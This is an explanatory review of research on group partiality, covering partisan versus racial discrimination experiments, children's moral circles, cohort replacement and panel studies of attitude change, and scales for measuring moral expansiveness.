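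This keeps the sample steady but does not make it representative, because the target is the site's average visitor, not the average American. It also cannot correct for anything the site does not record, such as how curious visitors are about prejudice. It does not remove the effect of generational turnover either, since a twenty-year-old in 2020 was born thirteen years after a twenty-year-old in 2007.

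The main trends are still similar with and without the weights, among people who had never taken an IAT, and among both those who came for an assignment and those who came by choice. Charlesworth and colleagues add that representative polls broadly agree with their results. The data are therefore good evidence that attitudes among people like these visitors weakened and then partly recovered, but weaker evidence of how much the whole country changed.

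### Has party replaced race?

A decline in racial preference might mean that people have become less partial, or that they have begun to favour others on another basis. Political party is the obvious candidate in the United States. Iyengar and Westwood (2015), in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, cite surveys in which Americans' feelings towards their own party stayed about the same over several decades while their feelings towards the other party became much more hostile.

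Marriage is a useful measure because it brings an outsider into the family. Iyengar and Westwood cite earlier research in which American parents, unlike British parents, became much more likely to say they would be unhappy if their child married into a family that supported the other party. In a 2009 survey, only 9 per cent of American married couples paired a Democrat with a Republican.

That figure should be compared with the share of Democrat-Republican couples that random pairing would produce. If, to use made-up numbers, 35 per cent of spouses were Democrats and 30 per cent Republicans, that share would be 2 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 21 per cent. A gap between the actual and random shares need not come from dislike. People tend to meet partners who live near them or went to the same university, and couples may come to agree about politics after they marry. What people say about a child's hypothetical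 marriage is more direct evidence of a preference, though objecting in a survey is easier than acting on the objection.

Iyengar and Westwood's experiments compare party and race more directly. In one, 1,021 participants read about two school leavers and chose which should get a scholarship. Some participants chose between a president of the Young Democrats and a president of the Young Republicans, both white. Others chose between a white candidate and a Black one, with no information about party.

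About 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans picked their own party's candidate. In the other task, 73 per cent of Black participants picked the Black candidate, but so did 56 per cent of white participants. The comparison is imperfect because the white candidate led a club for future investment bankers, which may have put some people off for reasons unrelated to race.

### Choosing between Ana and Bo

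Another of their experiments comes close to the choice between Ana, who shares the agent's ethnicity, and Bo, who shares her convictions. The researchers gave each of 814 Democrats and Republicans 10 dollars per round to divide with a second player. Over four rounds, each participant met a player who shared their race and party, one who shared only their race, one who shared only their party, and one who shared neither.

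Some participants played a dictator game, in which the other player keeps whatever the participant gives. The rest played a trust game, in which the researchers triple the gift and the other player may return some of it, so giving can be an investment.

In the dictator game, players gave 68 cents more to someone who shared their party and 8 cents more to someone who shared their race, though the researchers could not distinguish the 8 cents from zero. A player like Bo would therefore have received about 60 cents more than a player like Ana. In the trust game, Democrats gave members of their own party 63 cents more and Republicans gave theirs 24 cents more. Players gave 7 cents less to someone who shared their race, a difference that was also indistinguishable from zero.

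*Tribalism in America*, a later study, used similar games with a national sample in May 2019 and reports further evidence of polarisation by party and ideology. So party loyalty affects what people do with money as well as how they answer surveys. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that groups built on moral agreement favour their own side more than groups built on trivial tastes.

However, participants who discriminate by party may be just as biased by race and simply more willing to show their party bias. Iyengar and Westwood attribute the contrast to social norms, which discourage Americans from discriminating by race but not from treating political opponents badly. They also gave about 2,000 adults a short version of the IAT. On average, white participants preferred white people by 0.16 and Black participants preferred Black people by 0.09, so racial preferences remained.

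The difference between the parties was still larger on this test. Republicans and Democrats were 0.95 standard deviations apart in their implicit attitudes to the parties, compared with 0.61 for white and Black participants' attitudes to race. But people choose a party partly because they like it, and they don't choose their race. This explains some of the extra distance between Democrats and Republicans.

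### Do people dislike the other party or just partisans?

One objection is that surveys and experiments that appear to show hostility towards the other party instead measure a dislike of partisanship. Someone who says she wouldn't want a Republican son-in-law may be picturing a man who keeps lecturing the family about taxes, and she might dislike a Democrat who did the same nearly as much.

The objection is plausible for questions about marriage, which usually leave out how enthusiastic the in-law is about politics. It explains less about the scholarship choices, since both candidates were presidents of political clubs and participants still overwhelmingly chose the one from their own side.

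In a further experiment with 1,252 people, Iyengar and Westwood added a player whose party participants did not know. In the trust game, participants gave members of their own party 30 cents more than they gave this player, and members of the other party 63 cents less. We can estimate what explains these differences if we assume that participants add an amount, *f*, for their own party, subtract the same amount for the other party, and subtract a further amount, *x*, for anyone with a party. Then *f* − *x* is 30 cents and *f* + *x* is 63 cents, so *f* is 46.5 cents and *x* is 16.5 cents.

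On these assumptions, a general dislike of partisans could explain why the penalty was larger than the bonus. It could not explain the 93-cent gap between the amounts given to the two parties, because *x* cancels out in the subtraction. In the dictator game, the bonus (67 cents) was larger than the penalty (63 cents), which implies no general dislike. The objection therefore weakens Iyengar and Westwood's conclusion that hostility matters more than loyalty, but their evidence that people discriminate by party remains.

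A more serious difficulty is that party and race are linked in the United States. If a white Republican thinks of the Democrats as the party of Black Americans, his hostility to a Democrat may still come from a racial preference.

Iyengar and Westwood partly address whether party is just a proxy for race. Both candidates in their party task were white, and in the games they varied the other player's race and party separately, so participants were not using party merely to guess someone's race. Implicit attitudes to party and to race were also only weakly correlated, at 0.13.

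But people may still judge a white Democrat by the racial groups they associate with his party. The Polarization Research Lab describes three studies by Westwood and Peterson in which participants played trust games and the researchers varied how well the other player treated them. Experiences that changed participants' opinions of a racial group also changed their opinions of the other party, and vice versa. If the two attitudes move together like this, a decline in one cannot simply cause an increase in the other.

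### Party and older divisions outside the United States

For *The tie that divides*, Westwood, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) ran trust games in Great Britain, Belgium and the Basque Country of Spain, and compared the results with those from the United States. They chose places with very different histories. In the Basque Country, for example, separatist violence had killed more than 800 people before a ceasefire in 2011.

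| Place | Older division in the experiment | How large was it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White and Black | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Great Britain | Christian and Muslim | 57% of the party gap |
| Belgium | Flemish and Walloon | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Basque Country | Basque and Spanish | Indistinguishable from zero |

In all four places, participants gave supporters of their own party nearly one unit of currency more, out of ten, than they gave supporters of other parties. In the Basque Country, participants gave the same amount to a supporter of their own party whether that person was Basque or Spanish. *Political Competition, Partisanship and Interpersonal Trust in Electoral Democracies* (Carlin and Love, 2018) reports a similar pattern in eight democracies, where trust depended more on party than on the social identities behind the parties.

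Two things make the Basque result less surprising. The researchers stated the party outright but indicated ethnicity only by surname, which participants may have overlooked or found uninformative. Basque parties also disagree mainly about independence, so a person's party reveals their side of the national conflict far better than a surname does. The division between Basques and Spaniards may now be based on opinion rather than ancestry, but still be as much about the Basque Country as before.

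Westwood and colleagues found that Basque and Spanish participants trusted the other player most when ethnicity and politics both matched and penalised players who matched on only one. An agent in Bilbao might therefore favour Di, who shares both with her, and be about equally suspicious of Ana and Bo, who each share only one.

None of these experiments measured change over time. Westwood and colleagues cite research from the early 1980s in which British and Dutch voters were already more hostile to their political opponents than Americans were, so a large party gap in Britain today may not be new. Carlin and Love found that the American gap disappeared immediately after the killing of Osama bin Laden, which suggests that people can stop discriminating by party when they are thinking about a common enemy.

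### Did partiality fall or move?

In the United States, group preferences seem to have weakened along some lines and strengthened along another. Between 2007 and 2020, both expressed and implicit preferences between racial groups and between gay and straight people weakened. Meanwhile, hostility between the political parties had been growing since the 1980s.

It is much harder to show that one caused the other, or that the losses and gains balance. The scores on race and the feelings about parties come from different people and use different scales, so nobody can subtract one from the other to tell whether Americans are less partial overall. After 2020, racial preference rose slightly while the parties remained bitterly divided. If people had a fixed amount of partiality to distribute, racial preference should have kept falling, so the rise counts against that idea and suggests that both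 can increase at once.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion outside the United States. Explicit biases fell in the 33 countries taken together up to 2019, but we cannot tell from the European experiments whether party loyalty grew in the same period. The Global Universalism Survey found that people in most countries strongly favour family and friends, and neither the decline in racial bias nor the growth of party hostility shows whether that preference has changed.

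Where party has become more important relative to race, it is also doubtful that people have moved towards "other features" in the sense the thesis requires. People choose their party, unlike their ancestry, and it carries some information about their convictions. In Belgium, left-wing voters gave more to left-wing voters from the other language group than to right-wing ones. In Britain, Labour supporters penalised Liberal Democrats less than Conservatives, whose views were further from their own. These participants were apparently responding at least partly to what the other person believed.

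The scholarship experiment suggests that party membership itself counted for more than grades. Iyengar and Westwood gave some candidates a perfect grade average of 4.0 and others 3.5, so participants sometimes had to choose between the better student and the one from their own group. In the race task, white participants chose the white candidate with a probability of 0.64 when he had the better grades and 0.29 when he had the worse ones. In the party task, by contrast, grades had no significant effect. Even when the Republican was the better student, Democrats chose him with a probability of only 0.30.

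## Do individuals change, or are they replaced by people who start elsewhere?

Average bias among Project Implicit's volunteers fell between 2007 and 2020, but different people took the tests each month. It may have fallen because people changed their minds, or because young people with other attitudes replaced older ones. An agent who puts Ana first and later puts Cy first has changed her preference. If she always puts Ana first and her daughter always puts Cy first, preferences in their society have changed without either of them changing her mind.

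People may also change before they are old enough to appear in surveys of adults, so it makes sense to begin with childhood.

### Does concern widen as children grow up?

Many philosophers and psychologists have assumed that small children care about family and friends, and only later learn to care about anyone else. One reason to expect this comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that as children and adolescents get better at reasoning, they come to recognise that all human beings have value, whatever their society's conventions say.

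Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, argue that concern instead narrows in some respects. They review research in which children, mostly aged five to ten, judged who has an obligation to help or protect whom. Younger children recognised obligations to distant people and to animals more often than older children and adults did.

In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) report two studies of 1,140 children and adults from Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. The children heard stories about a child who was hungry or had fallen over while a parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby, then said whether that person had to help.

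Younger children in all five countries generally thought that everyone, including strangers, had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan still thought that friends and strangers had to help as well, and older children in Uganda said so even more often than younger ones did. So concern doesn't narrow everywhere as children mature.

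The researchers suspect that differences in individualism and collectivism explain the pattern. But in a passage quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2022), they acknowledge that collectivism emphasises obligations to one's group, not necessarily to strangers. Children in Japan or Uganda may have assumed that the strangers in the stories belonged to their own community, in which case their answers are less universal than they seem.

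Other research also suggests that culture matters. House and others studied eight societies and found that people's views about the correct social norm predicted how adults in the same society behaved towards others. Kanngiesser and others asked 686 children aged six to eleven from five cultural settings about helping and sharing. The children considered these acts less desirable when someone had requested them. The size of this effect varied between cultures but mostly did not change with age, so some cultural differences seem to exist by the age of six.

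The stories about bystanders are only indirect evidence of whom the children themselves would put first. An older American child who says a stranger doesn't have to help may still hope the stranger does. In another American study covered by the 2025 review, older children thought someone who helped a stranger was nicer than someone who helped a friend, whereas younger children thought them equally nice. Older children may care about strangers as much as before, but may have learned that people owe more to those close to them.

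### Distance, groups and animals

In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) asked 406 American children aged five to nine and adults about pairs of strangers. Some pairs lived within walking distance, and others would have needed a plane to meet. In the first of two experiments, they explained that people can help from far away by donating money, then asked whether one person would have to help the other.

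Children of about six were more likely than older children and adults to say yes, and they paid less attention to physical distance. They tended to explain their answers by mentioning how bad the situation was ("She might have broken her leg"), while older children more often said that people can choose what they want to do. So the younger children were responding to need, the feature that favours Cy.

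Marshall and Wilks also varied how socially close the two strangers were. In one experiment, some pairs liked the same food, music and games. Adults thought that similar people had more of an obligation to help each other, but younger and older children did not. In the other experiment, the researchers told participants whether the two people belonged to the same group. Participants generally thought that people had more of an obligation to help members of their own group, with no trend with age.

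This last finding is the most relevant to group identity, though the 2025 review discusses only the results on physical distance. The finding suggests that children can have a wide scope, meaning a broad idea of who has to help, while already distinguishing between groups and accepting some partiality.

Children value people less relative to animals than adults do. Marshall and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilks, Caviola and others in which American adults and children aged five to nine chose whom to save. Children tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person, while adults typically saved one person even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Researchers have since found the same pattern in Poland and Spain.

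Children therefore seem to learn to sort by species rather than grow out of it. Neldner and others gave children a version of the moral expansiveness questionnaire and found that four-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their moral circle, while ten-year-olds put more people there. In another study, adults relied more on an animal's category and less on its features than children did. They were more likely to ignore information about how intelligent an animal was if it belonged to a species that people usually eat.

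Adults who are compared with children were born decades earlier, when people may have taught children different things about animals. At forty, today's children may still be more willing to save the dogs than today's adults are. Comparisons between six- and eight-year-olds largely avoid this problem.

Marshall and colleagues suggest several reasons why concern might narrow. Children may learn that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another. They may better understand what friendship or a long distance involves. They may also pick up the attitudes of the adults around them. In the first two cases the child is better informed, so the change would not be moral drift. But a child has drifted if they start ranking people far above pigs only because everyone else does.

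### What children say and what they do

Children's behaviour gives more support to Kohlberg's expectation. As they get older, they give more stickers to strangers and are more willing to give up something of their own to correct an unfair division. They also become more willing to correct inequalities between children of different races and to share equally with outsiders. But toddlers readily help strangers, and some studies have found that children discriminate more as they grow up. Marshall and colleagues think the evidence on behaviour is too mixed for firm conclusions.

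They focus on judgements partly because behaviour also depends on how much a child would have to give up and on what other people are doing. This is a sensible way to study what children believe about obligations, but it limits how well the results can support the claim that concern narrows. A six-year-old might say that everyone has to help strangers and keep all her stickers, while a ten-year-old says that nobody has to and gives strangers half of his. It would be odd to infer from their answers alone that the six-year-old cares more about strangers.

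The questions about family and distance also did not make children choose between two people in need. A child who thinks everyone has to help both Ana and Cy might still help Ana first. The review mostly covers children up to age ten, so it provides little evidence about adolescence, when Kohlberg expected moral reasoning to develop further.

### Do children move from membership to conduct?

A child who lets an outsider into a group because of the outsider's behavior makes a choice much like the one between Ana and Bo. Mulvey, Hitti and colleagues (2014), in *Context Differences in Children's Ingroup Preferences*, gave this kind of choice to 207 American children aged 9 to 10 and 522 aged 13 to 14.

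The children imagined a club with room for one more member. One candidate belonged to the same group as the club's members but disagreed with one of the club's norms. The other was an outsider who agreed with it. The groups were boys and girls for about half of the children, and two local schools for the rest. Some clubs normally divided 100 dollars equally with another club, and others kept 80 dollars for themselves. The table shows the share of children who chose the outsider.

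| The club's norm | What the outsider wants | Age 9 to 10 | Age 13 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the money equally | An equal division | 90% | 78% |
| Keep 80 dollars | 80 dollars for the club | 42% | 55% |

If children had cared only about membership, all four figures would be zero. If they had cared only about agreement with the club, all four would be 100 per cent. If they had cared only about equality, the top row would be 100 per cent and the bottom row zero, because in the bottom row the candidate who wants equality is the insider.

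A rough calculation helps to separate these motives. Averaging the two rows cancels out the effect of equality, and leaves 66 per cent of younger children and 66.5 per cent of older ones choosing the outsider. So the balance between membership and agreement hardly changed with age, though both may have become more important. Half the difference between the rows measures the effect of equality, which was 24 percentage points for the younger children and about half that, 11.5, for the older ones.

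Mulvey and colleagues think that adolescents are better than younger children at balancing fairness against loyalty to a group. But in both rows the older children were also more likely to pick the candidate who would get the club more money. The children's explanations fit Mulvey and colleagues' view better, since those who chose the outsider in the bottom row nearly always talked about how well the group would function, though people don't always mention money when it influences them.

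Conduct affected participants' choices even when it was not morally important. When the norm was to wear the club's shirt, 80 per cent chose an outsider who would wear it over an insider who wouldn't. When the norm was not to wear the shirt, 61 per cent chose the outsider who agreed with the norm. Age made no difference to these choices. Membership mattered more when the outsider came from another school than when the outsider was of the other sex.

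These results do not show a shift from membership to conduct between ages nine and fourteen. Conduct already outweighed membership for most of the younger children, except when favoring conduct meant choosing someone who wanted an unequal division. Earlier research cited by Mulvey and colleagues suggests that by age eight, children understand that loyalty to a group's norms can matter more than membership. If there is a shift, it probably happens before age nine.

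The two age groups were different children, so nobody observed a child changing. The younger children answered an interviewer's questions, while the older ones filled in a survey in groups of 25 to 30. Talking to an adult may have made the younger children more eager to sound fair, although a pilot test found no difference between the two methods.

### How a population changes when nobody does

Among adults, average attitudes can change because older people die and younger people with different attitudes take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

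Suppose 40 per cent of a population is in an older group and 60 per cent is in a younger one. Thirty per cent of the older group and 50 per cent of the younger group support including some minority. Half of the older group then dies, and an equal number of new adults, 80 per cent of whom support inclusion, take their place.

| | Rate of support | Share of population before | Share after | Supporters before | Supporters after |
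|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older group | 30% | 40% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Younger group | 50% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Newcomers | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Everyone | | 100% | 100% | 42% | 52% |

Support has risen from 42 to 52 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Two opinion polls would show the same rise if nobody had died and a tenth of the population had switched from opposition to support.

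Excluding the newcomers from the later poll would not solve the problem. Among the survivors, 45 per cent support inclusion (36 ÷ 80), three points more than in the whole population before. The increase comes entirely from the deaths of people who were less supportive than average. Finding out whether the survivors have changed requires comparing their later answers with their own earlier ones.

The speed of a change in average support helps show whether individuals changed their minds or were replaced. If newcomers replace 1.5 per cent of adults each year and their support is 50 points higher than that of the people they replace, the average rises by 0.75 points a year. Even with a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, it would rise by only 1.5. Apart from migration, a much faster change must involve people changing their minds.

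Over several decades, attitudes could change greatly either because individuals change their minds or because people with different views replace them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, point out that in 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later this view was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, stopped asking about it.

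### Age or generation?

In almost every country in the Global Universalism Survey, younger adults divided money more equally between strangers and people close to them than older adults did. People may become less universalist as they age, or recent generations may have grown up more universalist and may stay that way.

The survey took place in a single year, so anyone who was 40 years older was also born 40 years earlier. Suppose that 25-year-olds give a stranger 40 per cent of the money on average and 65-year-olds give 34 per cent, a difference of 0.15 points for each year. Let *a* be the effect of being a year older and *c* the effect of being born a year later. The survey then tells us only that *a* − *c* = −0.15, which is compatible with very different futures:

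- If *a* is −0.15 and *c* is 0, people become less universalist with age, and the average stays the same as long as the population's age structure does.
- If *a* is 0 and *c* is 0.15, each generation is more universalist than the last, and the average rises by 6 points in forty years.
- If *a* is −0.35 and *c* is −0.20, people become less universalist with age and each generation is also less universalist than the last. The average falls by 8 points in forty years, even though the young are more universalist than the old in every survey.

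Repeating the survey would help, but events such as a war or a recession can affect everyone at once. Let *p* be the change per year from such events. Since the year of a survey equals a person's year of birth plus their age, researchers can estimate only *a* + *p* and *c* + *p* from repeated surveys. They need a further assumption to separate the three, for example that ageing has no effect after thirty. If they interview the same people again, they can see whether individuals change, even if they can't tell why.

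### A different answer without a change of mind

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently without having changed their values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens because it affects whether developers can train AI systems to follow people's moral preferences.

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a random order and with the patients' features rearranged so that participants would not remember the comparisons.

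The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when more features conflicted.

Inconsistency on this scale can look like a change with a direction. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 have a settled preference for helping Cy and 30 for helping Ana, but each of them gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time. If we ask them twice, we should expect these results:

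| | Choose Ana the second time | Choose Cy the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Ana the first time (34 people) | 25 | 9 |
| Choose Cy the first time (66 people) | 9 | 57 |

Nobody's preference has changed, although eighteen people seem to have changed their minds. Nine switched from Ana to Cy, which is 26 per cent of those who first chose Ana, and nine switched from Cy to Ana, which is only 14 per cent of those who first chose Cy. Someone who interviewed only the 34 people who started out favouring their own ethnic group might conclude that a quarter of them had moved from group identity to need.

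Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in their study were not merely random. Participants were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult, considered more features or took longer to decide. But this pattern does not show that their values changed, since someone nearly indifferent between two patients can easily be swayed by something trivial.

Some participants may have changed how they decided. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The 147 people with the most consistent answers and models came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they cared about, or been tired and looking for a short cut.

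Another 153 people were inconsistent on both measures, and the weight they gave to different features shifted more. The researchers report that this shift increased strongly over the sessions, but they measured it as a running total of the changes between sessions, which can never go down.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show why someone's preferences have changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

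### Do adults settle or keep changing?

Interviewing people a third time helps distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how people answer the same question over the years. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a stable tendency to answer a certain way, and passing influences affect only that day's answer. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it, so a change lasts until something else changes it.

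Suppose a woman rates her support for including a minority at 2 out of 5 in one interview and 4 in the next. If her disposition is settled, the best guess for the third interview is the average, 3. If she is updating, it is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two models in one equation:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, the first two answers are equally informative about the third, as the settled model predicts. The closer φ is to 1, the more the second answer matters relative to the first, which is evidence of updating. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

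They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years, in overlapping groups between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of updating on about 40 per cent of the questions, and the proportion was over half for questions about race, gender and several other subjects.

One example is the question of whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If they all had settled dispositions, about half (129) should have repeated the new answer in the third. In fact 147 did, and the 18 additional people make up less than 1 per cent of the sample.

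That figure is probably too low, because some of the 129 people expected to repeat their new answer by chance may also have made a lasting change. If *x* people made a lasting change and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*) ÷ 2 = 147, so *x* is 37. This is about 1.6 per cent of the sample, twice the original estimate but still very few people.

Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most questions fewer than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change, and that on no question was the share above 5 per cent. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reports even stronger support for the settled model, using a different statistical method. Vaisey and Kiley analysed each question separately in each group of respondents, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them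 and the updating model in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, owned a gun and went to bars.

In the 2020 analysis, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed evidence of updating, an exception that matters for group preferences. Prominent politicians, including Barack Obama, endorsed gay marriage during those years, and Kiley and Vaisey think this made people more willing to reconsider. Support for legal marijuana also grew, but they found much less evidence of lasting individual change, so they attribute that growth mainly to cohort replacement.

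People under thirty also updated more than older people on some questions. On one of these, whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared after thirty. Changes of political party lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were, perhaps because joining a party is a public act that other people reinforce.

If everyone had become more favourable to a minority by the same amount, the method used in 2020 would not have shown it in φ, because the constant α would have absorbed the change. The 2021 analysis makes this limitation less worrying. A simple model with no lasting individual change and no change in the average fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably, so for most questions there was apparently little shared change to miss, at least within four years.

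Four years is a short time, however. If 1 per cent of people made a lasting change every two years, always in the same direction, 15 per cent would have changed after thirty years. If newcomers replace 1.5 per cent of adults a year, as assumed earlier, they would replace about 45 per cent of adults in that time. Replacement would probably still contribute more if the generations differed greatly, but individual change would no longer be negligible.

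Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, contrasts findings from short panels with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes change after major life transitions. Lersch uses six long-running panels and a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people can keep changing. Few people marry into another ethnic group, emigrate or lose their faith in any given four years, so a survey of that length could find almost no lasting change in its respondents' group preferences even if most people who go through such an event come to favour different people afterwards.

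## Has the range of beings people care about grown, shrunk or changed shape?

The evidence so far covers a few decades at most. The best-known claim about how moral concern changes is about the size of the moral circle over thousands of years.

In his *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolence at first includes only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. He thought standards and conduct could differ from age to age, but expected every age to move in the same direction. *The Narrowing Circle*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes Lecky's account of this expansion in order to dispute it.

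Peter Singer used the same image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that altruism has broadened from the family and tribe to the nation and race, and that people are beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. He also makes the normative claim that reason requires this broadening to continue until altruism includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect.

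The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a later version in 2011, drawing on the civil rights and gay rights movements of the twentieth century. Kirkland et al. (2022) cite him for the view that people's growing capacity for reason, along with other Enlightenment values, helped widen the circle.

Most of the stages in Lecky's and Singer's lists are defined by group membership. Even concern for all humanity can be based on group membership, if someone cares about people because they are human and not because they can suffer. So the circle of concern could have grown for most of history without any shift away from group identity.

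Crimston and colleagues write that there seems little doubt that moral boundaries have expanded. They support this mainly with examples: hundreds of millions of people think it is wrong to eat animal products, campaigners want basic rights for chimpanzees, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Many of the people who avoid meat probably come from Indian families that have been vegetarian for generations. The Māori campaigners who won the river's new status had fought for it for 170 years and regard the river as an ancestor, so the law recognised a concern they already had.

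A run of expansions could also occur by chance. Gwern mentions the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that evolution seems to progress towards complexity only because organisms cannot become simpler than the simplest living thing. The same could be true of moral circles. Suppose eight societies each start out caring only about the family, the first ring. In every period, half of the societies at each ring move out one ring. The other half move in one ring, or stay if they are already at the first. After three periods, three societies are at the first ring, three at the second, one at the third and one at the fourth. The average has doubled from one ring to two, only because no society could move further in than the first ring.

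### How researchers measure a moral circle

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale in *Moral expansiveness*. Participants place 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, in the four zones described earlier, which are scored from 0 (no moral standing) to 3 (the highest moral standing).

Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, report average ratings from a sample of Americans they recruited online.

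| Category | Entities | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Family member, close friend, partner | 2.90 |
| In-group | Fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.06 |
| Revered people | Charity worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
| Marginalised people | Person with a mental disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 1.79 |
| Out-group | Person of another religion, supporter of the opposing party, foreigner | 1.54 |
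| Environment | Old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 1.36 |
| Highly sentient animals | Dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals | Fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
| Plants | Apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 1.05 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

These averages add up to about 47 points out of a possible 90. Participants' ratings varied little for family and friends (a standard deviation of 0.27) but much more for everything else (0.65 to 0.84). A high total therefore mostly reflects concern for strangers, animals and nature.

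The in-group and the out-group are 0.52 points apart, and the in-group and villains are 1.60 points apart. Conduct therefore makes about three times as much difference as membership here, but the comparison is uneven because the villains have done terrible things, while the outsiders are only foreign or hold other views.

The total partly predicts what people say they would do. One hypothetical question asked how many people, animals or trees an evil dictator would have to threaten before participants would give their own lives to save them. Participants with higher totals said they were somewhat more willing to sacrifice themselves (a correlation of 0.24).

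Totals also depend on which entities researchers choose. Participants who were more conservative on economic issues had lower totals on the full scale (a correlation of −0.25). Crimston and colleagues also tested a short version with one entity from each category, which left out refugees, terrorists and national leaders. On that version, the correlation was −0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

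How the question is asked also affects the size of the circle people report. In their earlier review, Crimston and colleagues describe experiments by Simon Laham in which people who decided whom to exclude drew larger circles than people who decided whom to include. People who had to think of three members of their circle also reported a larger one than people who had to think of fifteen, presumably because fifteen are hard to think of.

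### Do people who care about strangers care less about their families?

In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) measured concern by asking 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 rings. The first ring was the immediate family, the ninth was all people on all continents, the tenth was all mammals, and the outer rings included aliens, rocks and finally all things in existence. The rings did not overlap, so units given to the extended family did not also count for the immediate family.

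More conservative participants gave more of their units to humans (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation was similar (0.26) when participants said how people should ideally divide the units, so both sides seem to approve of their own priorities.

The researchers also calculated the size of each participant's circle by multiplying the units in each ring by the ring's number and adding the results. Like any single score, this total can be the same for people who allocate their units very differently. Someone who gives 50 units to her immediate family (the first ring) and 50 to mammals (the tenth) scores 50 × 1 + 50 × 10 = 550. Someone who gives 50 to acquaintances (the fifth) and 50 to everyone else he has ever met (the sixth) also scores 550, though he gives nothing to his family or to animals.

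In a separate task, participants clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle. A click showed where a person's concern ended, not whom they cared about most. Liberals tended to click further out, and the heat maps of these clicks later became a meme. Dolan (2026) reports in the PsyPost news article *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and families. The original caption may have encouraged this misreading because it describes the maps as showing the "highest moral allocation".

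A fixed budget also means that people can give more to one ring only by giving less to another, so Waytz and colleagues let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation between conservatism and that share fell to 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between participants. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in the total they gave, but that result is hard to interpret because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, and a few huge numbers can hide any pattern among the rest.

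Kyle Fiore Law and others tested the claim in the meme directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They used ratings from a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 3,201 people in earlier online studies and 899 new participants. Liberals and conservatives both gave their highest ratings to those closest to them, and people who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones. When the new participants also divided 100 points, liberals gave slightly fewer than conservatives to family and friends and more to plants and future generations, but both groups still gave family and friends the most. Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern for distant beings.

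This is good evidence against the claim that liberals put strangers first. It is weaker evidence that near and wide concern do not compete, because neither task can settle that. Dividing 100 points forces a trade-off, since points given to one group can't go to another. A trade-off could hardly show up in free ratings, because almost everyone gives a family member the maximum (the average was 2.98 out of 3 on the short version of the scale). An agent who used to weigh her brother ten times as heavily as a stranger, and now weighs him five times as heavily, might rate him 3 both times. Some people may also give high ratings to everything, which would make near and wide concern seem to go together.

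Concern for close people and concern for distant ones are more likely to compete when people have to divide limited time or money, as when the universalists described earlier gave less to local organisations. A person can rate both her brother and a distant stranger highly, but she can't use the same evening to see her brother and to work for the stranger. Graham et al. (2017) suggest that most people feel both that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend their concern as far as they can.

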